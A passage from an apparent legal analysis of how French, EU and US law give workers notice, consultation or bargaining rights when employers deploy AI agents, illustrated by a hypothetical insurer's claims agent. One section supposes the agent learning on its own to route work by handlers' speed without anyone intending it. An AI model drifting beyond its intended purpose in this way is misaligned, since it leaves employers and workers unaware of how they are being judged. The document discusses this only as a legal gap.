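The ruling matters to employers whose staff started using AI before management introduced it. The French test does not depend on whether the employer can see what employees type, which mattered in the Hamburg case. Even if a few claims handlers had already been using a chatbot to check policy wording, the insurer could not present its agent as a continuation of that use.

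The Infopro Digital case also shows how limited a suspension can be. In *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (SNJ-CGT, 2025), the staff representatives complain that management switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and Digi, and not until late August. Experts studied the plans for two months, and both CSEs then gave unfavourable opinions. Management promised training but refused an AI charter and regular further consultation. By 9 December it had announced that the two tools would reopen.

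The following May, according to SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026), management announced that it would cut all 19 permanent sub-editor posts and create five posts for editors working with AI, citing a "technological transformation" as a reason. This is the representatives' account of a bitter dispute, but if it is accurate, the company justified the cuts by the change it had earlier denied.

### The Copilot trial that needed no consultation

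On 10 February 2026 a Paris judge annulled a CSE's appointment of an expert (25/57412). The employer was offering staff Copilot 365, Microsoft's conversational assistant, in a four-month trial for volunteers, with training sessions. The CSE had appointed the expert on the ground that this was an important project. The judge gave two reasons for the annulment, either of which would have been sufficient, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*.

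The first was that the employer had not yet decided to deploy Copilot permanently, and a limited trial at this preparatory stage did not require consultation. CMS adds that the Court of Cassation has long treated temporary changes to working conditions as lacking importance. CMS accepts that a CSE could demand consultation if a trial dragged on and risked presenting it with a fait accompli.

Second, the judge dismissed as hypothetical the CSE's claims that Copilot would devalue or eliminate jobs and intensify work. Copilot was not assigned to specific tasks or posts, and it had no effect on the organisation of work. The judge added that higher productivity does not in itself endanger employees' health.

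CMS thinks the CSE would also have lost if it had relied on the introduction of new technology, because that ground still requires some foreseeable effect on work or workers, and the judge had found no precise one. That seems right for a general assistant that employees can ignore, although another Paris judge had taken a broader view five months earlier. That case was about MedIAGen, a platform at the broadcaster France Télévisions that gave staff access to generative AI and let them build their own assistants. Its use was also optional, but about 800 employees had been using it since spring 2024, and the company wanted to offer it to everyone and had promised greater operational efficiency in its own documents. The judge ordered consultation and suspended the deployment.

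### What decided the cases

| Decision | System | How employees used it | Consultation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, January 2024 | Platform for recording time per task | Temporary trial after a decision to adopt such a system | Yes |
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several AI applications | Pilot covering all employees concerned | Yes |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Writing, summarising and transcription tools | Available for work at two press companies | Yes |
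| Paris, September 2025 | MedIAGen | Optional; about 800 users, with plans to include everyone | Yes |
| Paris, February 2026 | Copilot 365 | Four-month trial with volunteers | No |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | ChatGPT and an editorial assistant | Available to staff at a media company | Yes |

A pilot's duration helps the employer when the pilot has a fixed end and a real decision follows it. No judge set a number of months below which a pilot is exempt. A court rejected a temporary pilot in January 2024 because management had already committed itself, but a four-month pilot of Copilot was acceptable.

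Whether use is voluntary matters less than the Copilot order might suggest. MedIAGen's users were free to ignore it, and the employer still lost. A voluntary tool can change the work of people who never open it, for instance if managers begin to expect them to work as fast as those who do.

The judges looked more closely at tasks and posts. Transcribing interviews and rewriting articles are recognisable parts of a journalist's job, so a judge could say what the tools might change without waiting for evidence. The CSE could not identify any particular task or post that Copilot might change.

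The effect on the **organisation of work** distinguishes the cases less clearly. The Copilot judge found no such effect, whereas the MedIAGen judge considered a potential effect enough. These are first-instance orders and do not bind other judges. The appeal ruling carries more authority, but it concerned tools made available for ordinary editorial work and did not settle how long an employer may experiment.

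The Cour de cassation does not appear to have ruled on AI under Article L. 2312-8 yet. Its most relevant recent decision, *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), concerns Konbini, an online media company that planned to dismiss nine people, including a quarter of its journalists. The CSE appointed an expert, arguing that this was an important project because the remaining journalists would have more work. The court upheld the annulment of the appointment because the project was only a preliminary outline, with no new organisation of the newsroom planned yet.

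That ruling gives employers a reason to keep early plans for AI projects vague. A CSE that appoints an expert as soon as it hears of "possible automation in claims" may not yet be able to show that an important project exists, but if it waits until the agent is running, it may be too late to influence the decision. Appointing the expert on the ground of new technology should make the lack of early detail less of a problem, since that ground does not require an important change, though the Konbini ruling did not address it.

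### A three-month pilot at the insurer

Suppose the insurer wants to run its claims agent on real claims with all 60 handlers for three months before deciding on general use. It has not consulted its CSE.

The employer would rely on the Copilot order. Its trial is a month shorter than the Copilot trial, and it can say that the board will decide only after seeing the results. If CMS is right that the order's first reason was sufficient by itself, it would not matter that the agent changes more than Copilot did.

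The second reason does not help the insurer, because paying small claims is a precise task and claims handler is a specific post. The organisation of work changes on the first day, since handlers no longer receive the small claims. The pilot is also not voluntary in the way that opening Copilot is, because handlers cannot opt out of having the agent pay claims before they reach anyone's desk.

This probably weakens the first reason as well, because an assistant is easier to describe as experimental when employees can close it and go on working as before. The agent would be doing part of the department's ordinary work, under real conditions, for everyone in it, which closely resembles the Nanterre pilot. A judge would also want to know whether the insurer had already decided to adopt the agent. A three-year contract with the supplier, a published date for general use or a budget that already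 assumed fewer handlers would suggest that it had.

The CSE would do well to plead new technology first, because the argument that a temporary change is not important applies only to a claim based on an important project. On the new-technology ground, the CSE needs to show at most a foreseeable effect on work, which the insurer's own description of the agent would establish. A judge would therefore probably order consultation before this pilot could go ahead.

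The insurer could design a smaller trial in which five handlers volunteer and the agent takes claims only from their queues and stops on a fixed date. The outcome of a dispute would be harder to predict. The CSE would have a reasonable case because the volunteers' tasks would still change, but it could easily lose because the pilot would no longer reach all the employees concerned and would look more like a test of whether the product works.

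Running the agent on closed claims, without paying anybody, would be safer still. The insurer could compare the agent's decisions with those the handlers made at the time and measure how often it was wrong. This is a test, not yet a deployment, because the agent handles no real work. But it would not show how the handlers cope with a day of only difficult claims, or whether they begin to approve whatever the agent proposes. The insurer can learn that only from a live pilot, which is the best practical argument for letting employers experiment before they consult.

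French law requires the employer to consult before each decision in a project that is decided in stages. The insurer can therefore consult on the pilot, run it, and return to the CSE with the results before deciding on general use. But if the CSE appoints an expert and uses the full period both times, the process takes about seven months, more than twice as long as Allianz needed to launch Nemo. Without experts it takes about five. Some recent collective agreements provide for informing the CSE before a test, and CMS thinks a CSE that is kept informed is less inclined to demand a formal consultation.

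If the insurer went ahead despite the suspension, a penalty of €1,000 a day throughout a 90-day pilot would come to €90,000, which it might consider affordable. Obeying the suspension could be more difficult, because the handlers would have to take back the small claims. An insurer that had let temporary contracts expire while the agent was running might no longer have enough handlers.

### Have judges stretched the text?

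Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who also works for CMS, argues in the CMS article *Intelligence artificielle* that the MedIAGen judge ordered consultation on a mere suspicion of risk. Loiseau accepts that the 2017 wording no longer confines the CSE to particular effects, but attributes the change to the merger of the old works council with the separate health and safety committee, after which the law no longer had to divide effects between them. On this reading, some effect must still be identified. The CSE need not prove that harm has occurred, but it should point to a foreseeable risk on objective grounds. It cannot appoint an expert first and then use the report to justify the consultation.

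The facts partly support this criticism. The judge acknowledged that MedIAGen's effect on employees was not precisely known. Hundreds of people had been using it for months, so the CSE had some opportunity to collect examples. A later commentary, CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA*, makes a similar complaint about an order in which the judge found that replacement software was new technology even though the old program already used AI.

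But the employer writes the specification, chooses the supplier and holds the usage data. If the CSE had to demonstrate the effects before it could ask about them, it would often need the information that consultation is supposed to provide. The text does not clearly support Loiseau's reading either, since parliament or the government could have kept a general reference to effects when merging the two bodies. For a general-purpose assistant, I still expect judges to disagree about how much the CSE has to show. An agent with assigned tasks is an easier case, because the employer has to decide which work it will take over before switching it on.

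Another question is whether a late consultation is worth ordering. Solidaires objects to employers imposing a tool and consulting afterwards, and advises CSEs to act before deployment even when management calls the project an experiment. By the time a system is running, the employer has paid for it, managers have defended it and employees have adapted to it. Loiseau shares this concern but concludes that a judge should suspend a system already in use only if the employer can still take the CSE's opinion into account and correct how it uses the tool. A company can switch off software more easily than it can reverse an office move, and the MedIAGen judge considered that the final decision could still benefit from the CSE's views.

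Only some effects of piloting the claims agent are easy to reverse. The insurer can reduce the agent's payment limit to zero in a minute, but it cannot as easily recover payments already made or rehire handlers who have left. After a long pilot, the remaining handlers may also be out of practice with the simple claims on which new colleagues used to learn the job. A consultation during the pilot could still change the agent's settings, but it might come too late to discuss how many people the claims department needs.

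## Duties triggered by the purpose of the system: European Union law

French courts look at how a system affects people's work, but under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689), the duty to tell workers depends on the system's purpose. The Act lists uses that need extra safeguards and classes systems with those uses as high-risk. The insurer's claims agent, as launched, has no listed employment use, so the Act would not entitle the insurer's 60 handlers to notice. However, a small change in how the agent distributes claims could make it high-risk.

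### A notice with very little in it

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) requires employers to tell the affected employees and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at work, that the employees will be subject to it. The duty applies to employers as "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, as opposed to the "providers" that develop and supply it.

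Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk AI system at work, that they will be subject to it. It does not require employers to consult them, explain the system's logic or leave any time between the notice and the launch. An email on Friday about a system that starts on Monday would probably be enough, unless national rules on informing workers set a longer period. Article 26(7) requires employers to follow those rules where they apply.

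The notice reaches workers whom the older duties miss. According to Recital 92 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, workers still need information about planned high-risk systems where the conditions for other information and consultation duties are not met. Article 26(7) sets no minimum number of employees, so it would cover the 15-person brokerage that falls below the 2002 directive's thresholds. It also covers German employees without a works council.

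The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26, far above the German fine for failing to inform a works council. But the authorities impose these fines, and the Act gives workers only a right to complain to them. It has no procedure like the French one, in which workers' representatives can ask a judge to suspend the system.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers and allow more favourable collective agreements. In France, for example, an insurer that has sent its notice must still consult the CSE.

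### Postponed to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the EU published a regulation that amended the Act. Summaries of the amendment can leave it unclear whether the notice to workers under Article 26(7) is delayed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), for example, reports a delay to "obligations for high-risk AI systems" without singling out that article, and most of those obligations concern how providers build and test their products.

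The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment. The only exception is Article 6(5), on the Commission's guidelines. Article 26 is in Section 3, so employers do not yet owe the notice it requires.

The official reasons for the delay apply poorly to the duty to inform workers under Article 26(7). Recital 40 of the amendment refers to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A provider may well need a standard to show that its system is accurate enough, but an employer does not need one to tell workers about the system. The legislators exempted Article 6(5) from the delay but not Article 26(7).

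Some workers may not receive notice until after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the insurer started using an agent in November 2027 that assigns claims by each handler's speed, it would owe no notice in December, and perhaps none for years. The exemption could even cover later buyers, since recital 39 applies it to every unit of a type and model if the provider lawfully sold the first one in time. A court might decide that an employer introducing the system in 2029 still has to tell its staff, because that recital deals mainly with providers. But Article 111(2) refers to "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers.

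The exemption should matter less for agents than for most software because suppliers replace the underlying models so often. An employer would still benefit from arguing that a new model does not change the agent's design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 despite the exemption.

Article 86, which is outside the postponed sections, gives people a right to an explanation of the part that a listed high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. It has formally applied since August 2026, but it is hard to see how a worker could use it yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1, which is postponed.

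### The employment uses in Annex III

Point 4 of Annex III has two parts. The first covers recruitment: systems for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The second covers people who already have the job. A system falls under it if its intended purpose is to

- make decisions affecting the terms of the working relationship, promotion or termination;
- allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics; or
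- monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour.

Whether the claims agent is covered depends mostly on the words "on the basis of". Any system that hands out claims allocates tasks, but only some decide who gets a claim based on what they have recorded about that person.

| What the insurer uses the agent for | Listed employment use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying claims of up to €1,000 | No | It makes decisions about customers' claims |
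| Sending each remaining claim to the next free handler, sorted by type | No | The allocation depends on the claim and the queue |
| Sending motor claims to handlers with motor training | Unclear | A qualification may or may not be a personal characteristic |
| Sending urgent claims to the handlers it has measured as fastest | Yes | The allocation depends on individual behaviour |
| Scoring handlers by how often they overrule it | Yes | This evaluates performance |

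The first row shows the list's main weakness for agents, which is that it does not include taking over a large part of somebody's job. The Act's legislators were concerned with software that evaluates workers, but an agent can make workers redundant without evaluating them. An insurer could automate every claim below €5,000, halving its handlers' work, and Article 26(7) would not require it to notify them. It would have to notify employees before using a simple scheduling program that favours punctual staff.

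A listed system is exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated analysis of a person's performance at work. An agent that measures each handler's speed to distribute claims profiles the handlers, so the insurer's supplier could not avoid the high-risk classification by calling the routing a minor administrative step.

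The insurer probably could not avoid high-risk classification by having a team leader approve each day's allocation. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, with a consultation until 23 June. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the key issue in employment is whether the system materially influences the decision. Even when a manager formally decides, a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences how the manager evaluates workers or which candidates advance. A team leader who takes half a minute each morning to accept the agent's list contributes little to the decision.

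The Commission's guidelines will not be binding. Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and these could specify how early the notice must come and what it should contain.

### When nobody has fixed the agent's purpose

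Classification under the EU AI Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works well for a program sold to rank job applicants, but a general-purpose agent has no such fixed use. Its supplier may sell it for "business processes", and an insurer that deploys it then decides what it does through written instructions.

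Suppose an operations manager adds a sentence to the agent's instructions, telling it to give urgent claims to the fastest handlers. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The insurer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, in addition to the notice. The manager may not know that adding the sentence has legal consequences. Article 25 is also in the postponed Section 3, so insurers have until December 2027 to decide who may edit an agent's instructions.

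Classification is harder if nobody writes that sentence. The manager might only tell the agent to settle claims as quickly as possible. The agent then finds from the approval times in the log that some handlers are faster, and starts to favour them. It is now allocating tasks by individual behaviour, although neither the supplier nor the insurer intended this in any ordinary sense. A literal reading of an intended-purpose test would leave the system outside the high-risk class.

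There are two ways to close this gap, but neither is entirely satisfactory. The first is to infer the purpose from the agent's permissions. An employer that gives an agent both handlers' approval times and the power to assign claims should expect it to use those times when assigning claims. This is sensible, but it would class many agents as high-risk for things they never do. The second is to treat the employer as having adopted the purpose if it discovers the pattern and leaves the agent running as before. That reading is closer to the text, but handlers would receive notice only after being subject to the system for months, although Article 26(7) requires it beforehand. It would also give employers a reason not to check what their agents do.

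The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, when managing risks, to consider uses that they did not intend but could foresee. This duty does not help here, because it arises only once the system is classed as high-risk.

Combinations of agents raise a similar problem. The insurer might buy one agent that forecasts how many claims the department can handle and another that routes them. Neither supplier describes its product as a tool for judging staff. If the forecasting agent produces a figure for each handler and the routing agent uses it, the two together do what the list describes. If an employee of the insurer connected them, it seems fair to treat the combination as one system and the insurer as its provider. But an agent that can delegate may find and query the other without anyone having decided to connect them.

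Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists "complex or agentic systems" among the subjects that the Commission's draft clarifies. Guidance can clarify whether an employer should assess two connected agents together, but it cannot replace the Act's test of intended purpose. The 2026 amendment lists agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies" in a new annex, but the annex is a set of codes for the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems. Providers of employment systems assess their own products, so the new code does not affect the insurer.

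The easiest safeguard for an insurer is probably to withhold individual approval times from the routing agent, or to supply them only as a department-wide total. The agent then cannot sort people by speed, whatever its goal, and the insurer can show an authority why the system is not high-risk.

### What data protection law already requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the postponement does not affect it. It applies to the processing of personal data, so it covers any of the agent's logs that identify a handler from the first day.

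Articles 13 and 14 require the insurer to tell each handler why it processes their data, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. If the agent's supplier can read the logs, the insurer must disclose that too. An employer must also inform people before using their data for a new purpose. This rule suits agents because new instructions can change how an agent uses data without any other change to the software. For example, an insurer that told handlers it kept approval times to trace wrong payments would have to inform them again before letting the agent assign claims according to handlers' speed.

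Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An employer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can state their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The employer must also explain the logic involved and the likely consequences.

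Article 22 may not cover the routing of claims to handlers on a fixed salary. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that it covered Uber's automatic assignment of rides to drivers, but a driver without rides earns nothing, while a salaried handler earns the same whichever claims arrive. The insurer's handlers would have a better case if their bonus depended on the number of claims closed, or if the agent gave one of them so few that dismissal became likely. Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, however, the Court of Justice treated the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, the team leader's quick approval might not take the allocation outside Article 22.

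Article 35 is the closest thing to a consultation duty in the GDPR. Before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, an organisation must assess the impact. Under Article 35(9), it must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". A plan to measure 60 employees with new technology and assign them work accordingly very likely requires this assessment. But the employer initially decides whether asking is appropriate, and it can cite commercial interests or security as reasons not to ask. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, it should record why it did not ask, or why it went ahead against the views it received, but the GDPR does not require it to give the employees those reasons.

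Many workers receive little information in practice. The Finnish newspaper article *Pomoni on algoritmi* (Demokraatti, 2026) reports a Commission survey in which 62% of respondents knew that their employer used digital technology to manage work, but only 18% had received a detailed explanation. These figures do not prove that employers broke the law, because they cover digital management in general, including simple systems that need little explanation.

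The main limit would remain even if compliance improved. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can satisfy data protection rules while setting unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. An agent can also satisfy those rules while taking work away. Paying a small claim involves no handler's data, so the GDPR, like the German monitoring right, gives handlers no say over the payment limit.

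### Platform workers have stronger rights

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) sets out much fuller duties towards people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes these duties as the EU's first on algorithmic transparency. They cover automated systems that monitor people or that take or support decisions about them, whether or not the systems are high-risk.

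**Information.** A platform must disclose that it uses or is introducing an automated monitoring or decision-making system, what data and behaviour the system tracks, and what kinds of decisions it takes or supports. It must also disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Workers' representatives receive comprehensive details before the system is used and before changes that affect working conditions. Individual workers receive a shorter version by their first working day and before such changes. Both can request the information again at any time.

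The platform must consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to the introduction of these systems or to "substantial changes" in their use. This duty uses the 2002 directive's definition of consultation, so the platform still makes the final decision. The representatives can choose an expert if they need one to form an opinion. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate.

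**Human review.** Only a human may decide to suspend or end somebody's account or contract. Workers can demand an explanation of these and other significant decisions, and if they ask for a review, the platform must reply with reasons within two weeks. At least every two years, the platform and the workers' representatives must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect people. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, it must correct the system or stop using it.

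The platform must also seek workers' views in its data protection impact assessment and give the result to their representatives. The GDPR requires seeking such views only "where appropriate".

These rules would suit the claims agent well, but they do not apply to an ordinary office. If the insurer used a labour platform to send freelance assessors to inspect water damage, the platform would have to tell them which parameters determined who received the next inspection. The salaried handler who reads the assessor's report would have no such right under the directive, even if the insurer's agent chose the handler in much the same way. European companies no longer fit the original justification for this distinction, which was that platforms managed people by algorithm and other employers mostly did not. In an October survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap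 firms used AI or algorithmic management.

Even platform workers may not have these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In mid-October it was not fully in force in any of the 27, according to *Zero for 27* (2026) on the personal blog Thoughts of European. Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to adopt the necessary laws on 30 November, in *EU* (2026). The Commission did the same on the day of the deadline, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Some states may have finished since mid-October, but it is unclear how many, and very unlikely that all of them did. Workers in a state that has not adopted the laws cannot normally enforce the directive against a private company.

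### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission has promised to extend protection to conventional employment through a Quality Jobs Act. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped it would be adopted in early December 2026, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The proposal was still unpublished on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, according to the building workers' federation EFBWW. The content of that chapter is therefore not yet known.

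The Commission's consultation papers indicate only the general direction of the Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) names algorithmic management and AI at work as one of five priority areas. Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) adds that it was still undecided in August whether there would be one directive or several, and whether every area would lead to new measures. A chapter on algorithmic management could therefore contain anything from consultation rights like those of platform workers to a duty to inform that adds little to Article 26(7).

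The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution adopted on 17 December, calls for binding legislation. Freshfields says that employers would have to explain an AI tool's purpose, logic and potential impact, and that the proposal extends to self-employed workers. The explanation of impact would be the most useful part for the insurer's handlers, because it could cover the small-claims work they are about to lose, which neither the GDPR nor Article 26(7) requires the insurer to mention.

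The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *Quality Jobs Act* (2025) calls for a separate directive on AI at work, mandatory union involvement in decisions to deploy AI, and a right for workers to challenge and overturn decisions made by AI. Mandatory involvement could mean anything from a meeting to a veto. ETUC's general secretary, Esther Lynch, later complained that the Commission's consultation "shies away from the clear and incisive solutions needed", in a statement published by industriAll Europe.

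Unions do not all put AI first. The three federations behind the December rally, which represent workers in construction, food and transport, said they would judge the package on whether it contained binding rules on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. If the Commission has to give up one chapter to keep another, not all unions will defend the one on algorithmic management.

The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue for collective bargaining over a system's introduction and design, because telling workers shortly before installation gives them no real influence. They would also require employers to assess risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems and remain responsible for software bought from outside suppliers. Under that last requirement, the insurer could not blame a fraud check it cannot explain on the supplier of its second agent.

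BusinessEurope (2026), the main confederation of European employers, began its reply to the first consultation by stating that quality jobs "are a result of competitiveness". On that view, a rule that delays useful systems can harm the jobs it is meant to protect. Employers also have a fair point about overlapping duties. An insurer that used an agent to assign claims by speed in 2028 could owe a GDPR notice, an impact assessment, an AI Act notice and a national consultation for that one agent. A fifth procedure would add paperwork and might not give the claims handlers any new information.

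But the duties overlap most for systems that measure people. For an agent that only takes over work, the AI Act and the GDPR require almost nothing, so the handlers depend on the 2002 directive and national law. A new law could reduce the duplication and fill that gap, for instance by letting one consultation satisfy all the duties and extending it to agents that only take over work.

Workers are unlikely to benefit from a new directive soon. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws was five years later. At that pace, a directive proposed now would apply to the insurer's handlers from around the end of 2031.

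## Bargaining and individual notice: the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general law like the 2002 directive and no works councils. Private-sector employers must negotiate with a union if most of the employees concerned have chosen one, but only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Some states now require notices to individual workers, mostly about AI systems that help make decisions about a particular person. Australian employers must discuss major technological change with their staff even where there is no union, but only after they have decided to make the change. Employees in the United Kingdom have rights modelled on the directive but usually have to ask for them.

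### What an American employer must bargain over

Under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935, an employer and a recognised union must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", known as mandatory subjects. The employer may not change these on its own until the two sides have agreed or reached an impasse, the point at which more talks would be useless. After an impasse, it may put its last offer into effect. Neither side has to agree, so the union's influence depends largely on what it can offer and whether it can strike. Many contracts rule out strikes while they are in force.

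The claims handlers' pay is plainly a mandatory subject of bargaining, but it is much less clear that the insurer's decision to give their work to an AI agent is one. The Supreme Court has not settled this question for automation, and lawyers on both sides would start from the same two cases.

In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The court held that the company should have bargained over the decision itself. The company had not changed its basic operation or made any capital investment, and it wanted to cut labour costs, which it could have negotiated with the union. The court also upheld an order to restart the maintenance operation and reinstate the workers with back pay. But three justices wrote in a separate opinion that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the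 core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed 35 people. The court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract. For decisions of this kind, an employer must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. It must still bargain over the effects on employees, such as severance pay, transfers and the order of dismissals. In a footnote, the court said it was expressing no view on automation.

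The insurer would compare its agent to the labour-saving machine, while the union would compare it to the contractor in *Fibreboard*. The union's comparison is closer for many agents. An insurer that pays an outside supplier a monthly fee to settle the same claims for the same customers has invested little capital and has not changed its line of business. If the insurer justified the project in its own papers by the savings on handlers' salaries, the union can also argue that it might have offered savings itself. The insurer would have a stronger case if it wanted the agent to pay customers within minutes at night, because wage concessions could not achieve that.

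Even a union that loses this argument can bargain over the effects, and the employer must give it the chance while it still has some influence. If the employer refuses, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, typically orders only a limited period of back pay, with a minimum of two weeks. For 20 dismissed handlers, that might cost the insurer less than a short delay to the project.

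The insurer may also have settled the matter years earlier in its union contract. Many such contracts have a clause that reserves certain decisions to management, sometimes including those about new technology. The Board has changed its position more than once on how explicit the clause must be before the union loses its right to bargain.

### What the union can find out

A recognised union can request information that it needs to bargain or to enforce its contract, and the test of relevance is lenient. Information about the employees it represents is presumed relevant, so the union could ask for the agent's record of how it distributes claims among handlers. The union would have to explain why it needed other material, such as the supplier's contract or the agent's error rate on claims it pays on its own. The explanation would be easy if the insurer had justified the deployment by saying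 that the agent makes fewer mistakes than people.

Confidentiality can limit this right. In *Detroit Edison* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed an employer to withhold aptitude test questions from the union, along with the scores of employees who had not consented to their release. An insurer could make a similar argument about its fraud rules, because they stop working once people know them. It would normally have to discuss a compromise, such as showing the rules to an expert bound to secrecy, before refusing outright.

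Unlike a French CSE, an American union can request information without waiting for a new project. For example, it can ask for an agent's logs in the second year of a contract. But it has to know there is something to ask about, and agents can change without any announcement.

| The insurer's plan | With a recognised union | Without a union |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the agent and keep all 60 handlers | Bargain over significant effects on working conditions, and possibly over the decision; answer information requests | No duty to tell them under the NLRA |
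| Deploy it and dismiss 20 handlers | The same, including severance pay and the order of dismissals | No general federal duty to consult or give notice |
| Close the claims department and dismiss all 60 | The same, and probably 60 days' notice | Probably 60 days' notice |

The 60-day notice period comes from the federal WARN Act, which applies to employers with at least 100 employees. The Act covers the shutdown of an operating unit at a single site if at least 50 people lose their jobs. Under the regulations, the test is whether the work of the unit's employees has effectively ended, which weakens any argument by the insurer that the unit had not shut down because the agent was still settling claims.

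The NLRA protects collective protest even by handlers without a union, so the insurer may not dismiss them for jointly signing a petition against the agent. But an insurer that created its own version of a works council could break the law. The Act bars employers from dominating or supporting a labour organisation, and in 1992 the Board applied that rule to staff committees that a non-union company had set up to discuss working conditions. The insurer can ask its handlers for ideas, but it risks a complaint if it negotiates with a committee it created.

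### The Hollywood writers' clause

Unions with enough bargaining power can write their own rules on AI. The Writers Guild of America obtained such rules from the film and television studios in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. The text in WGA (2023) is still mostly in force. The current contract, WGA (2026), runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 and adds one new notice. The main terms are:

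- **Disclosure.** A company that gives a writer AI-generated text to work from must say so.
- **Pay and credit.** That text does not reduce the writer's fee or claim to a credit. If a company hands over an AI-generated screenplay to be rewritten, it must pay the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for work that starts from no assigned material.
- **Choice of tools.** A company may not make a writer use a program that generates scripts, though it may require one that checks for plagiarism. Writers need the company's consent before using generative AI themselves.
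- **Meetings.** At the guild's request, each company must meet it at least twice a year to discuss how it uses generative AI and how it intends to.
- **Licences.** Since 2026, a company must notify the guild in writing if it sells an outside firm a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on writers' work so that the system can create new material. The guild can then ask for a meeting, including about payment to writers.

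The rule on pay is the most useful for other workplaces. A studio can still generate a script, but the rule removes most of the saving from hiring a writer to repair it. The insurer's handlers face a similar problem with claims above €1,000, which reach them with a proposed decision attached. Management might say that these claims are already half done and raise the handlers' daily targets. A union could demand that each one count as a full claim, with the same time allowance as before.

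That would do nothing about the claims that the agent pays without a handler. Another part of the contract protects writers from being removed from the process. According to the guild's summary (WGA), many series must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. A claims union worried about the payment limit would do better to negotiate minimum staffing than to copy the AI clause.

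The new notice does not cover a studio that trains its own system or gives its scripts to an affiliate, and it does not let the guild veto a sale. The contract's definition of generative AI excludes "traditional AI" that performs operational and analytical functions. A language-model agent that schedules writers or ranks incoming scripts would be hard to classify because it generates text but does an operational job.

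The meetings come closest to consultation, because they cover intended uses as well as existing ones. They are subject to confidentiality agreements, so the guild may learn about a plan it cannot discuss with its members. But the contract preserves the guild's right to request information under the NLRA, and twice-yearly meetings should help it know what to request.

### Illinois and California: notice about decisions

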